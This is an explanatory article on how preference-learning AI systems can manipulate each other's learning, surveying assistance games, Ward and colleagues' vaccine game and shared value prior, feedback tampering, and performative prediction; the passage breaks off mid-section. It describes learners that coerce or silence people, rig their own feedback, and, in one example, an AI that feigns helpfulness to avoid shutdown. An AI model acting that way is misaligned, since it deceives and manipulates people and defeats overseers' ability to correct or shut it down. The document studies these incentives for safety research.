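# Strategic behaviour among AI systems that learn human preferences, and protocols to prevent it

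## Several AI systems learning what people want

Many AI systems infer what people want from their behaviour, such as which answers they rate highly, which objects they put back on a table, or how they set the heating. When several such systems learn from the same people or the same data, one can sometimes gain by changing what another learns. Research on this problem draws on game theory, which analyses decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and on AI research into how machines can learn human preferences. Very little work combines the two, so most of the relevant theory comes from related problems.

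Suppose Ruth and Karl share a flat, and each has a home assistant from a different maker. Ruth likes the flat at 19 degrees, Karl at 23. Both assistants monitor the same rooms and thermostat. If Ruth's assistant cools the flat for her an hour before Karl comes home, Karl may put on a jumper and leave the thermostat alone. His assistant will then wrongly record that 19 degrees suits him, even though nobody lied and nothing malfunctioned.

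One AI system can influence the preferences another learns even if the two don't share a home. Many companies train chat assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward function to people's judgements of a model's outputs, then train the model to score well on it. If two companies buy ratings from the same pool of raters, and those raters have spent a year using the first company's product, the second company's model learns preferences that the first company's product helped to form.

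Call any AI system that infers human preferences and acts on them a learner, and the person on whose behalf it acts its principal.

### One person and one learner

The usual formal model is the assistance game, in which a person and a learner share one reward whose parameters only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the original version, and their title remains a common name for it. (Inverse reinforcement learning means working back from someone's behaviour to the reward that the behaviour serves.) They write the game as M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, where

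- S is the set of states the world can be in;
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the person and to the learner, which the assistance-game literature calls a robot;
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions;
- Θ is the set of possible preference parameters, and R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward for a state and a pair of actions when the true parameter is θ;
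- P₀ is a probability distribution over the opening state and θ, and supplies the learner's prior;
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

Play begins with a draw of a state and a θ from P₀. The person sees θ and the learner does not, though both know P₀. At every step both see the state, choose their actions, observe what the other did and receive the same reward. A policy is a rule that turns everything a player has observed so far into an action, and a pair of policies has the value

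V(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ].

The person and the learner have no conflict of interest because both receive the same payoff, V. A game in which all players receive the same payoff is called a common-payoff game. Any policy that raises or lowers the learner's payoff changes the person's by the same amount, so the learner cannot gain from a trick that leaves the person worse off. Both do better when the learner knows θ, so the person has an incentive to teach and the learner to learn, even if nobody programs them to.

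In an example from the same paper, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person can make two items, and the robot can make either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the robot assumes the person chose as if working alone, it infers only that θ exceeds one half, estimates it at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. Fifty of each would have been worth 50. So a person who knows that the robot is watching makes one paperclip and one staple, which gives up 0.04. The robot correctly infers that the person values the two items almost equally and makes 50 of each, a gain of 3.2.

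Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the game has an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the learner's belief about θ (the probabilities it assigns to the possible values of θ). This makes the game much easier to solve than most games with hidden information. It also means that anyone who changes the learner's belief can change what it does next, which is harmless as long as the only other player has the same payoff as the learner.

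Real people are worse teachers than the theory assumes. In an interview with Filan (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell described the two-player game as the simplest base case of an assistance game, and said that biology, training and upbringing limit what a person can convey about a goal. These limits cause mistakes that reduce both players' reward, but they do not give the players conflicting goals. Several pairs of policies may also be equally good, a difficulty the 2016 paper leaves aside. If the person follows a policy from one pair and the learner follows a policy from another, they can do badly together even though they have the same goal.

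### Many people, many robots, one reward

The SCHooL project at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to extend this model to groups. It ran from September 2017 to August 2021 and worked on surface decluttering, in which mobile robots clear tables and workbenches by picking up objects and putting them where they belong. The project slides, *Scalable Collaborative Human–Robot Learning (SCHooL)*, start from the two-player game and give an example of teaching without words. The robot removes an object, the person puts it back, and the robot learns to leave it there.

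*SCHooL*, the project's poster by Goldberg, Abbeel and colleagues, models the general problem as an n-player cooperative Markov game in which only the humans observe the reward parameters θ. In a Markov game, the next state depends only on the present state and the players' current actions. The robots learn θ by querying the humans and observing other robots' actions. In the notation above, each player now has a set of actions, T and R depend on all the players' actions a = (a¹, …, aⁿ), and every player, human or robot, still receives R(s, a; θ).

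When robots can learn human preferences by watching each other, people have much less teaching to do. Suppose one robot sees Ruth put her mug back on the desk. A second robot missed this but later sees the first steer round the mug, and infers that the mug should stay. The inference works because both robots pursue the same reward and the second has a correct model of how the first chooses its actions. The first robot also has a reason to make its detour easy to interpret, since its own payoff rises when the second robot is better informed.

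Players who share a payoff have no conflict of interest, whether there are two of them or n. If they follow the combination of policies with the highest value, no player can gain by changing its policy alone, because that would raise the common payoff above its maximum. This argument doesn't show how to find those policies, and the computation needed to find them grows steeply as players with private information join.

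Research on teaching groups of robots has mostly assumed that the robots share a common reward. *Fleet-DAgger* (2023) studies fleets of robots that call on remote human operators when they get stuck and learn from the operators' interventions. It examines how to divide limited human attention among the robots for the benefit of the whole fleet. If the robots belonged to competing firms that hired the same operators, each firm would have a reason to claim more attention than its robots needed, which is a different problem from allocating attention well. Mattson (2026), in *Multi-Robot Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that methods for learning from demonstrations, corrections and preferences have yet to be fully extended to groups of robots. Because one human cannot steer many robots at once, his method lets a single supervisor teach a cooperative team by demonstrating to one robot at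 a time. He reports that it beats several other single-teacher methods by more than a factor of three.

### Separate principals and separate builders

The office-supplies example shows what happens when they are not. The person, now called the first user, has θ = 0.8, a clear preference for paperclips. She makes two paperclips, and the robot makes 90 more, which are worth 72 to her. A second user, who draws on the same cupboard and has his own learner, prefers staples, with θ = 0.2. The 90 paperclips would be worth only 18 to him. Before the first user starts work, his learner uses up most of the paperclip wire, leaving her enough for only one paperclip. She makes one of each. Her robot, which has no information about the wire shortage, infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each.

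The second user's payoff from the robot's output rises from 18 to 50, and the first user's falls from 72 to 50. An incentive like this, to influence another player's action in a way that leaves that player worse off, is called a manipulation incentive. The total payoff rises from 90 to 100, so a planner who cared only about the total might not object, but the loss falls on the person the robot was meant to serve. If both learners had received the first user's reward, using up the wire would have left the second learner 22 worse off, and it would have had no reason to do it.

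With several principals, the learners no longer share a single reward R(s, a; θ). Learner i instead receives R(s, a; θᵢ), where θᵢ represents its own principal's preferences, so one learner can benefit from another's false belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguished their game from the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer must induce an employee with his own desires to serve the firm. They wrote that an AI system's misalignment comes entirely from its ignorance of the reward. With a second principal, the principal–agent problem returns even if each learner is perfectly loyal, because the learners act on the conflicting desires of the people they serve.

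Stuart Russell, a co-author of that paper, directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where much of the work on assistance games comes from. Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, acknowledges that the two-player game treats humanity as one player and its machines as the other. He calls the case of several robots extremely important, "particularly when the robots are independently designed and not a priori cooperative". The report's plans mention systems that optimise for different subsets of humans, such as the shareholders of different companies, and might interact in unanticipated ways. The results it describes are about how agents reason their way to cooperation and about equilibria in symmetric games. Neither concerns learners that distort what other learners infer about a person. Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, repeats the passage on independently designed robots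 unchanged.

Independent design causes trouble even when the principal is the same. The two-player game gives both players the same P₀ and measures the best they could do if they coordinated perfectly beforehand. Two companies that build assistants for Ruth have not coordinated this way. One company's robot may move things to see whether she objects, and the other company's robot may take each removal as evidence that she wanted the thing gone. The second robot then learns something false about her preferences, even though both are trying to serve her. Commercial interest can also make the payoffs differ again, because a company that earns money when Ruth relies on its assistant has some reason to prefer that the rival assistant understand her badly.

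Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classify delegation to AI by the number of humans and then the number of AI systems. One person relying on one system is single/single delegation, and many people relying on many systems is multi/multi delegation. They expect single/single delegation to turn into multi/multi delegation soon after it works well, because outsiders will want a share in the control of a powerful system, its creators may disagree about how to use it, its owner can make money by selling copies, and rival groups will try to reproduce it.

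They conclude that a breakthrough in serving one person with one system can do harm if companies release such systems to different customers before anyone understands how the systems interact. In one of their examples, two self-driving cars meet, and each must respect the other vehicle while still protecting its own passenger well enough to keep the customer.

This argument is about incentives and has no theorem behind it. Critch and Krueger also present the hopeful view that people can coordinate on dangerous technology, as when governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. As a counterexample, they cite the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, which they attribute to trading algorithms run by competing firms. They decline to predict which precedent will hold and argue for working out the technical problems early.

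Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning each AI agent with its own user or company does not prevent conflict if those users or companies have diverging interests. They distinguish miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, in which agents cooperate where people want them to compete. The two assistants that misread each other in Ruth's flat are a case of miscoordination, while Ruth's and Karl's assistants are in conflict. Hammond and colleagues consider all these risks understudied, partly because groups of advanced agents were still rare when they wrote and partly because a single agent poses enough unsolved problems. They add that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon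 interact; a test of Ruth's assistant alone, for example, would find nothing wrong with it.

### Equilibria and mechanisms

Suppose Ruth and Karl replace watching and guessing with reports. Each assistant reports its principal's favourite temperature, and the thermostat is set to the average of the two reports. An assistant can report honestly or exaggerate by four degrees in the direction its principal prefers. Each payoff below is minus the number of degrees between the room's temperature and the principal's favourite, with Ruth's payoff first.

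| | Karl's assistant reports 23 (honest) | Karl's assistant reports 27 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth's assistant reports 19 (honest)** | −2, −2 | −4, 0 |
| **Ruth's assistant reports 15** | 0, −4 | −2, −2 |

If both assistants report honestly, the room is set to 21 degrees. Ruth's assistant can then do better by reporting 15, which lowers the average to 19, and Karl's can do better by reporting 27. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, and the only one in this table is for both assistants to exaggerate. The room is then still set to 21 degrees, but the log contains 15 and 27, so a third system that learned from it would be wrong about both people's preferences.

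A protocol fixes who may observe, say, contribute or commit to what, and in which order. A mechanism is a protocol that maps reports or contributions to outcomes, and sometimes to payments as well. Averaging is a poor mechanism for learning the truth. An alternative is to toss a coin to pick one of the two reports and set the thermostat to it. If the coin picks Ruth's report, a report of 19 gives her the temperature she wants, and a report of 15 leaves her four degrees too cold. If it picks Karl's, her assistant's report makes no difference. An honest report is therefore best for Ruth whatever Karl's assistant does, and the same holds for Karl. A mechanism with this property is strategyproof. The drawback is that the room is always right for one of them and four degrees off for the other, although the average error for each is still two degrees.

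Incentive compatibility is a weaker requirement than strategyproofness, because honesty only has to be an equilibrium. Suppose both assistants saw whether Karl left a window open, and each earns a credit if its report matches the other's. Each does best to report truthfully if the other does, so the mechanism is incentive-compatible. It is not strategyproof, because an assistant that expects the other to give a false report does better to give the same one. The difference matters when the systems come from different makers, since neither maker can count on the other's system being honest.

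These definitions come from economics and apply to any players, whether or not AI is involved. Critch and Krueger also draw on economics when they discuss several people who must tell one AI system what they disagree about. They want those people to regret their honesty no more than an honest bidder does in a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, where each participant pays the cost that its bid imposes on the others.

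They also point to a weakness of the Nash equilibrium as a test for software. It tests whether a player would change its strategy, but a program's owner can replace the whole program. Two programs are in a program equilibrium if neither owner, on seeing the other's code, has a reason to replace their own. Under the averaging rule, an assistant that always reports honestly would lose out every evening to one that exaggerates, and Ruth could buy a different assistant.

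### Four channels

Ruth's and Karl's assistants can interfere with each other's learning in several ways, and these differ in what a remedy would have to protect.

A learner can influence the person whose preferences it is learning. Examples include cooling the flat before Karl comes home and using up the paperclip wire. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* analyses the incentive to do this in a small game about vaccines. The standard model offers little protection because it assumes that the person's preferences, θ, are fixed. Russell concedes that this assumption could produce learners that freely modify the preferences they are supposed to serve.

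A learner can also change the data without anyone intending it, as the chat assistant did when its users went on to rate its competitor. In performative prediction, a deployed model changes the data on which it is later trained. When several models are in use, each can change the data of all the others.

When AI systems pool what they learn about people's preferences, each system's owner has a reason to let the others collect the data. Questions try users' patience, and an assistant that can copy answers from the shared data doesn't have to ask any. An owner who competes with the other contributors may also add false entries.

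The last channel, as in the thermostat game, is a false report to a system that acts on stated preferences. People can make such reports without any help from AI. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies one learner with several human principals and warns that the principals' strategic behaviour may complicate the learner's task.

| Channel | Who acts | What is distorted | Who loses |
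|---|---|---|---|
| The person | A learner that influences what the person sees, believes or is able to do | The behaviour from which another learner infers θ | The person, and the other learner's principal if that is someone else |
| The data pool | A deployed learner whose outputs change later behaviour and ratings | The data on which every later model trains | Owners of the other learners, and people whose preferences the new data hide |
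| Contributions to the pool | An owner or learner that withholds data or adds false data | The amount and accuracy of the shared data | Honest contributors, and everyone who relies on the pool |
| Reports of preferences | A principal, or a learner reporting for one | The θ that the receiving system infers | Principals who report honestly, and anyone who later learns from the reports |

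## Manipulating the person another system learns from

A learner infers preferences from its principal's behaviour, so anyone who can change that behaviour can change what the learner does next. Ruth's assistant did this when it cooled the flat, influencing Karl's assistant without interfering with it directly.

Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni and Francesco Belardinelli of Imperial College London described this problem and called it neglected in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, a three-page paper from 2022. Ward added definitions and a theorem in a longer post with the same title on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety research. Both start from the assistance game. Together they contain one worked example, one proposed remedy and one proof, but no experiments.

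### From one learner to several

Researchers had already studied learners that manipulate their own teachers. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Stuart Armstrong, Jan Leike and colleagues considered a learner that maximises its reward function while still learning it. Because the person's feedback determines the reward, the learner can gain by steering that feedback. They call a learning process riggable if the learner can push it towards a reward function that suits the learner. They call it uninfluenceable if nothing the learner does can manipulate it, in which case learning amounts to Bayesian updating, or revising probabilities in the light of evidence.

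A riggable process can make a learner act against every goal it might have. Suppose one candidate reward function gives 10 points and another gives 1, whatever the learner does, and the person is equally likely to settle on either. The learner can make the person settle on the first function in exchange for a 1-point deduction from its score. Doing so lowers its score under each function, but raises its expected score from 5.5 to 9.

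Tom Everitt and colleagues use the term "feedback tampering" for manipulating a user into giving feedback that raises the learner's reward without benefiting the user. In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Zachary Kenton and colleagues warned that language is a convincing medium for this. They said the known remedies either require reasoning that is hard to implement or limit the user's ability to correct a wrong reward function. As one alternative, they suggested having a second person, who doesn't talk to the system, judge its behaviour. Later experiments with language models, such as those in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), also concern this single-learner problem.

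A remedy that stops a learner from manipulating its own teacher does not stop a rival system from manipulating that teacher. If Karl's assistant treats his preferences as a fixed fact that it can only discover, it has no reason to distort his feedback, but Ruth's assistant still does. Better statistical reasoning would help Karl's assistant only if it knew or suspected what Ruth's assistant had done to the flat.

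In another line of research, learners change each other's rewards without going through a person. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) gave each learner a function for rewarding the others, and cooperation emerged. It left open how to stop a learner from using that function to exploit the others.

### Incentives in an influence diagram

Ward and his co-authors define incentives with influence diagrams, which are graphs of decision problems. Chance nodes stand for facts that no player controls, decision nodes for choices, and utility nodes for payoffs. An arrow into a decision node shows what the player knows when choosing, and an arrow into any other node shows what that node depends on. A multi-agent influence diagram assigns each decision and utility node to one of several players.

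Ward (2021), in *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, a set of slides, drew the manipulation of a rival's teacher as a path through such a diagram:

rival learner's action → target person's action → target learner's action → rival learner's reward.

Ruth's assistant could gain nothing this way if Karl's assistant ignored Karl's behaviour, or if Ruth didn't care what Karl's assistant did, because either would break the path. The slides also required that the rival's action be able to affect the target's reward, but not that it reduce that reward. By that definition, an assistant that helped Karl explain himself more clearly could count as manipulative.

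Ward's post of 2022 adds the missing condition and distinguishes four incentives:

- A player has a response incentive for a variable if a change in the variable would change the player's optimal decision. A learner has one for its principal's behaviour.
- A player has an influence incentive for a variable if, at a Nash equilibrium, the variable would have been different had the player followed a worse policy.
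- A manipulation incentive, as in the paperclip example, is an influence incentive whose target ends up worse off.
- A cooperation incentive is an influence incentive for another player's action that leaves that player better off.

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, wrote out the second definition formally. Let π = (πⁱ, π⁻ⁱ) be a Nash equilibrium, where πⁱ is player i's policy and π⁻ⁱ the policies of everyone else. Player i has an incentive to influence V if it has some policy π̂ⁱ, not a best response to π⁻ⁱ, such that

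V(πⁱ, π⁻ⁱ) ≠ V(π̂ⁱ, π̂⁻ⁱ) for all best responses π̂⁻ⁱ to π̂ⁱ.

To apply the test, replace the player's policy with a worse one, let the others adjust, and check whether V changes.

The definition doesn't mention purpose, so it includes side effects. If Ruth's assistant cools the flat only because Ruth will be home at five, and Karl puts on a jumper as a result, the assistant may still have an influence incentive for Karl's behaviour. The definition also describes optimal play. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a trained system may fail to act on an incentive because it has had too little data or training, and that it can be hard to decide which nodes and arrows belong in the diagram of a real system.

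For a single player making a single decision, researchers can read some incentives off the graph. Lewis Hammond and colleagues wrote in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) that existing work on incentives covered only this case, and hoped their framework would help extend that work to games. In the vaccine game, which has four players, the analyst has to find the equilibria first.

### The vaccine game

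Two teams, each consisting of a person and a learner, make vaccines during a pandemic. There are two types of vaccine, and the people disagree about the best mix. The reward of team j is

Rⱼ = θⱼN₁ + (1 − θⱼ)N₂,

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of vaccines of each type and θⱼ lies between 0 and 1. Each person knows their own θⱼ and the learners do not. The people first say which type they prefer. Each learner then makes either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each, the same quantities as in the paperclip example. Team M is the manipulator and team T the target.

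The two accounts of the game differ on how learner M manipulates person T. In the 2022 paper, learner M can commit to a threat to destroy all the vaccines, and person T's best policy is to give in and provide no truthful feedback. In the post, learner M can poison person T, who then provides no feedback at all.

Neither account gives a full set of payoffs. Both omit whether a team's reward includes the vaccines the other team makes, how likely each value of θ is, what learner T does if it hears nothing, and what team M loses by carrying out its threat. The reward formula doesn't include poison, so under that formula a poisoned person's only loss comes from her learner's ignorance.

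A simple way to complete the game is to count both learners' vaccines in both rewards and treat every value of θ as equally likely. If each team cared only about its own learner's output, learner M would have no reason to influence learner T. Without information about θ, a learner assigns it an expected value of 0.5. Making 90 vaccines of one type then has an expected value of 45, while making 50 of each has an expected value of 50, so the learner makes 50 of each.

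Now let θ be 0.7 for team M and 0.3 for team T. Learner M makes 90 items of type one, which are worth 63 to team M and 27 to team T. If person T speaks, learner T makes 90 items of type two, which are worth 63 to team T and 27 to team M.

| | Team M's reward | Team T's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Person T says she prefers type two | 90 | 90 |
| Person T says nothing | 113 | 77 |
| Learner M destroys all the vaccines | 0 | 0 |

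Silencing person T leaves team M with 23 more and team T with 13 less, so learner M has a manipulation incentive. The threat works because person T gets 77 if she stays silent and nothing if she defies it. Carrying out the threat would also leave team M with nothing, so a learner M that could reconsider would never do it. The example therefore has to assume that learner M can commit itself, an assumption that isn't needed for poison.

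By some definitions, the threat isn't manipulation. Carroll and colleagues find that definitions of manipulation draw on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and they regard covertness as a likely requirement. On their account, a person who knows about the influence and doesn't accept it is being coerced. Telling people what the systems around them are doing could therefore help Karl, who has no idea why the flat is cold, but it wouldn't help person T, who already knows about the threat.

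### The shared value prior

To remove the incentive, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli propose building into learners the assumption that different people want similar things. They call this the shared value prior and write it as

|θ_M − θ_T| < ε, for some small ε.

They state that manipulation is no longer optimal in the vaccine game if learner M adopts the prior with ε no greater than 1/18. The bound follows from the numbers of vaccines. Making 90 of type one is worth 90θ and making 50 of each type is worth 50, so making only type one is better if θ exceeds 5/9, which is 1/2 + 1/18. Similarly, making only type two is better if θ is below 4/9.

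Suppose person M prefers type one and person T prefers type two. Then θ_M is above 1/2 and θ_T is below 1/2. Because the two values differ by less than 1/18, θ_M is below 5/9 and θ_T is above 4/9. Both values therefore lie between 4/9 and 5/9, where the even split is better for both people. A larger ε would not guarantee this. If θ_M were 0.57 and θ_T were 0.49, the people would still prefer different types, but 90 vaccines of type one would be worth 51.3 to person M, which is more than the even split is worth.

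Under the prior, person T's answer contains information about person M. If the two people name different types, learner M should make 50 of each, but it cannot detect this disagreement if it silences person T. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli give the general rule that a learner will try to manipulate someone's action if influencing it is worth more than observing what the person would otherwise have done.

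This comparison comes from work on single decision-makers. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives graphical tests for two incentives, which *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains in terms of utility. An agent has an observation incentive for a variable if it could do better by seeing the variable before deciding, and an intervention incentive if it could do better by setting the variable at will. An agent can have both incentives for the same variable. In the vaccine game they compete, because a learner that forces person T's answer cannot also hear the answer she would have given freely.

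The completed game allows an estimate of the observation's value, which the paper doesn't calculate. Suppose ε is 1/18 and, for any value of θ_M, every value of θ_T within that distance is equally likely. If learner M has heard nothing from its own principal, person T's answer raises the expected value of learner M's output from 50 to about 67. Once person M has said "type one", the answer changes learner M's decision only if person T says "type two", which happens about once in 36 games. Switching to an even split then gains about 3.3, so on average the observation is worth less than a tenth of a vaccine.

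The prior has a much larger effect on the value of influence. Without the prior, learner M considers person T equally likely to prefer either type. Learner T's output is then worth 45 to team M on average, and silencing person T would raise this to 50. With the prior, learner M expects person T to agree with person M almost every time. Learner T's output is then worth about 67 to team M, and silencing person T would lower this to 50.

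With these payoffs, the shared value prior removes the incentive to silence person T, but mostly for a different reason from the one the paper gives. Once person M has spoken, learner M leaves person T alone because it expects learner T to make the right vaccine anyway. As ε shrinks to zero, the game becomes a common-payoff game, in which both teams share one reward. The value of information matters more at the start, before learner M has heard much from person M.

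### How long the protection lasts

The authors list five drawbacks. One is that observing person T becomes less valuable as learner M grows more certain of its own reward. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, raised this as his main objection in a comment on Ward's post. He called the prior a temporary solution at best, because a learner eventually learns all it can about its reward and then starts manipulating. He was already wary of building possibly false assumptions into learners, and thought it worse to do so for a temporary benefit.

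Ward accepted both points and replied that a learner might remain uncertain for longer if its principal were also uncertain, or if the model let preferences change with time and context. He wasn't sure he endorsed the shared value prior, but he thought an assumption about the training environment that encourages cooperation was the right type of solution. He had found it hard to think of a more robust solution, and he expected agents in a world with many powerful actors to have incentives to manipulate each other.

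In the completed game, Shah's objection is strongest when the prior is false. Suppose learner M knows that θ_M is 0.7. If the prior is true, θ_T must be above 0.64, so learner T will make 90 vaccines of type one and learner M has no reason to interfere. (A small incentive, worth at most 5, remains if θ_M is close to one half, because team M would then prefer an even split.) If the two people in fact disagree and θ_T is 0.3, the protection is temporary, because person T will sooner or later say "type two". A learner that can revise its assumptions will then realise that the prior was wrong and that silencing her is worth 23.

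Later models offer some support for Ward's suggestion about changing preferences. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated interaction between one person and one assistant. In each round the person has a new preference that the assistant can't see, and the process that generates these preferences may itself change. The assistant therefore always has something left to learn from the person's behaviour. The model has no rival assistant, though, so it doesn't test whether continuing uncertainty prevents manipulation. Preferences that can change may also give a rival more to manipulate. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines AI systems that can influence the reward function itself. If Ruth's assistant could gradually get Karl used to a cool flat, it wouldn't need to mislead Karl's assistant.

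Another drawback is that manipulation can be informative. Everyone gives in to a threat to destroy everything, but only people who care less give in to a milder threat. Suppose person T would lose 13 by defying the threat. If T prefers type two, staying silent loses T 40 − 90θ_T, which exceeds 13 only if θ_T is below 0.3. People with a strong preference therefore defy the threat and the others stay silent, so learner M learns something about T's preference while manipulating T. The paper also concedes that influence may be worth more than observation even with the prior.

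The prior may be wrong about people. The authors call it realistic for open-ended and general domains and cite work on moral psychology and shared human values, including Jonathan Haidt's book on why politics and religion divide good people. But two people who broadly agree about right and wrong can still differ by 1/18 or more in their preferences about vaccines or room temperature. The authors warn that a false prior could cause coordination failures. If Karl's assistant assumes that flatmates like similar temperatures, it may see Ruth turn the heating down and conclude that Karl wants the room cool.

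They also argue that designers have a selfish reason to adopt the prior, because a learner that can learn from everyone's behaviour serves its own principal better. In the post, Ward adds the condition that the prior must be correct. The completed game shows why this condition matters. Suppose θ_M is 0.9, θ_T is 0.1, and both learners have the prior. Each observes that the two people disagree, wrongly infers that its own principal is nearly indifferent, and makes 50 of each type. Both teams receive 100, more than the 90 they would get if each learner served its own principal's real preference. Both teams benefit from the mistake, but it doesn't last if the makers can change their products. If team M's maker removes the prior, its learner makes 90 of type one, which raises team M's reward to 131 and lowers team T's to 59.

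The remaining drawback is that a learner with the shared value prior may treat person T as what the authors call an information pump, questioning her to extract as much as possible. This can happen because the prior makes another person's honest behaviour valuable to the learner without making the learner care about that person. Ruth's assistant would no longer have a reason to mislead Karl, but it might pester him with questions about the heating.

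### When behaviour reveals nothing

Manipulation also harms anyone who later tries to learn from the target's behaviour. Ward's post proves a theorem about this. Let T be a target with reward function R_T, and let M be a manipulator. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. M can manipulate T arbitrarily, so that observers see T follow the policy m(T), where m is a mapping from targets to policies.
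2. M is indifferent about which targets follow which policies, in the sense that m(T) stays the same when T changes.

It concludes that the observed policy contains no information about R_T. By the first assumption, the observed policy is m(T), and by the second, m(T) doesn't change when R_T changes. Two targets with different preferences therefore behave identically.

Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of a learner's beliefs. After seeing a policy π, a learner assigns to each possible reward function R the probability

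P(R | π) = P(π | R) · P(R) / P(π).

If m(T) doesn't depend on R_T, then P(π | R) equals P(π) for every R. The two terms cancel in Bayes' rule, leaving P(R | π) = P(R), so the learner's beliefs don't change however long it watches.

The second assumption is essential. Suppose M can make people say anything, but silences only those who prefer type two and leaves the others alone. An observer who knows this rule can infer that a silent person prefers type two. Ward states as a corollary that, without the second assumption, someone who knows the mapping m can learn about the target's reward. He suggests that this might happen if some targets are easier than others to push into a particular policy.

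A manipulator with a stake in the outcome often has a reason to treat targets differently. In the vaccine game, a team M with θ_M = 0.7 gains by silencing people who prefer type two. Their silence would reveal that preference unless M also silenced people who prefer type one, which would cut the value of learner T's output from 63 to 50. But the theorem's conclusion doesn't depend on strict indifference. The proof requires only that m(T) not depend on the target's preferences, and indifference is one possible reason for that. For example, a manipulator that made everyone say "type one" would care what people said, but their answers would still reveal nothing about their preferences.

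Ward remarks that the loss of information may be less extreme in practice, because a manipulator may not have full control. He also observes that preferences can become unidentifiable even without manipulation, if the observer doesn't know whether it is taking place. Suppose a learner thinks there is a probability q that a manipulator makes everyone say "type one", and then hears that answer. If the two preferences were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person really prefers type one is 1/(1 + q). This is 1 if q is 0, two thirds if q is one half, and one half if q is 1. A learner in the vaccine game should still make 90 of type one as long as q is below 7/11, or about 64 per cent. Above that, it should make 50 of each, ignoring an answer that may well be honest.

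### From manipulation to deception

In the 2022 paper, the authors said they were working on a full classification of manipulation that would include deception, threats, offers and exploitation. Since then they have published mostly on deception and intention, and no experiment with the shared value prior appears to have followed. Their paper on deception in games, published a few months later, cites the vaccine paper and builds on the same idea of an influence incentive.

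In that paper, Ward and colleagues define an incentive to signal. One player has an incentive to signal a fact to another if it has an incentive to influence the other's decision, and this incentive would disappear if the other could see the fact directly. The incentive to signal is also an incentive to deceive if seeing the fact would change the other player's decision.

In the main example, an AI system has an even chance of being aligned with human preferences, and only the system knows whether it is. The system chooses whether to help people, and a human then decides whether to shut it down. If the system helped only when it was aligned, the human would learn to shut down any system that didn't help. Avoiding shutdown matters much more to the system than anything else, so it helps whether or not it is aligned. The human learns nothing from its behaviour and never shuts it down.

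The paper also proves that no player has an incentive to signal a fact that the other player always observes before deciding. If Karl's assistant could observe his preferences directly, cooling the flat would no longer mislead it. A preference-learning system cannot have this protection, because it cannot observe the person's preferences. A second theorem states that if player A affects player B's payoff only through B's decision, B does best when A is truthful. The vaccine game does not meet this condition, because learner M's own vaccines also count towards team T's reward.

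*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli) defines deception for learning agents, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues) defines the intention behind an agent's choice. An account of intention could distinguish an assistant that cools the flat to mislead Karl's assistant from one that cools it only because Ruth is on her way home. The three games in the 2022 paper on deception each involve one AI system and one human, so none includes a second learner that could draw the wrong conclusion from the human's behaviour.

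## Changing the data that everyone learns from

One learner can change what another infers without contact, as with the two companies that bought ratings from the same pool of raters. Each deployed model changes what people do, and every learner retrains on the resulting data.

The theory of this feedback comes from research on prediction in settings where people react to the forecasts. Its theorems cover predictors in general, whether the data are loan repayments, ratings or choices, so they apply to preference learning as far as their assumptions hold.

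### One learner and its own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave the basic model in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In one of their examples, a bank estimates a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains, the new data seem to confirm its estimate.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. In performative prediction, they come from a distribution D(a) that depends on the deployed model a. (The literature usually writes θ for the model, but θ already stands for a person's preferences.) Let F(a, a′) be the expected loss, or average prediction error, of model a′ on the data that people produce when model a is deployed. Perdomo and colleagues define two properties:

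- A model a is performatively stable if F(a, a) ≤ F(a, a′) for every other model a′. It is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining returns the same model.
- A model a is performatively optimal if F(a, a) ≤ F(a′, a′) for every a′. This comparison includes the change in the data that each alternative would cause.

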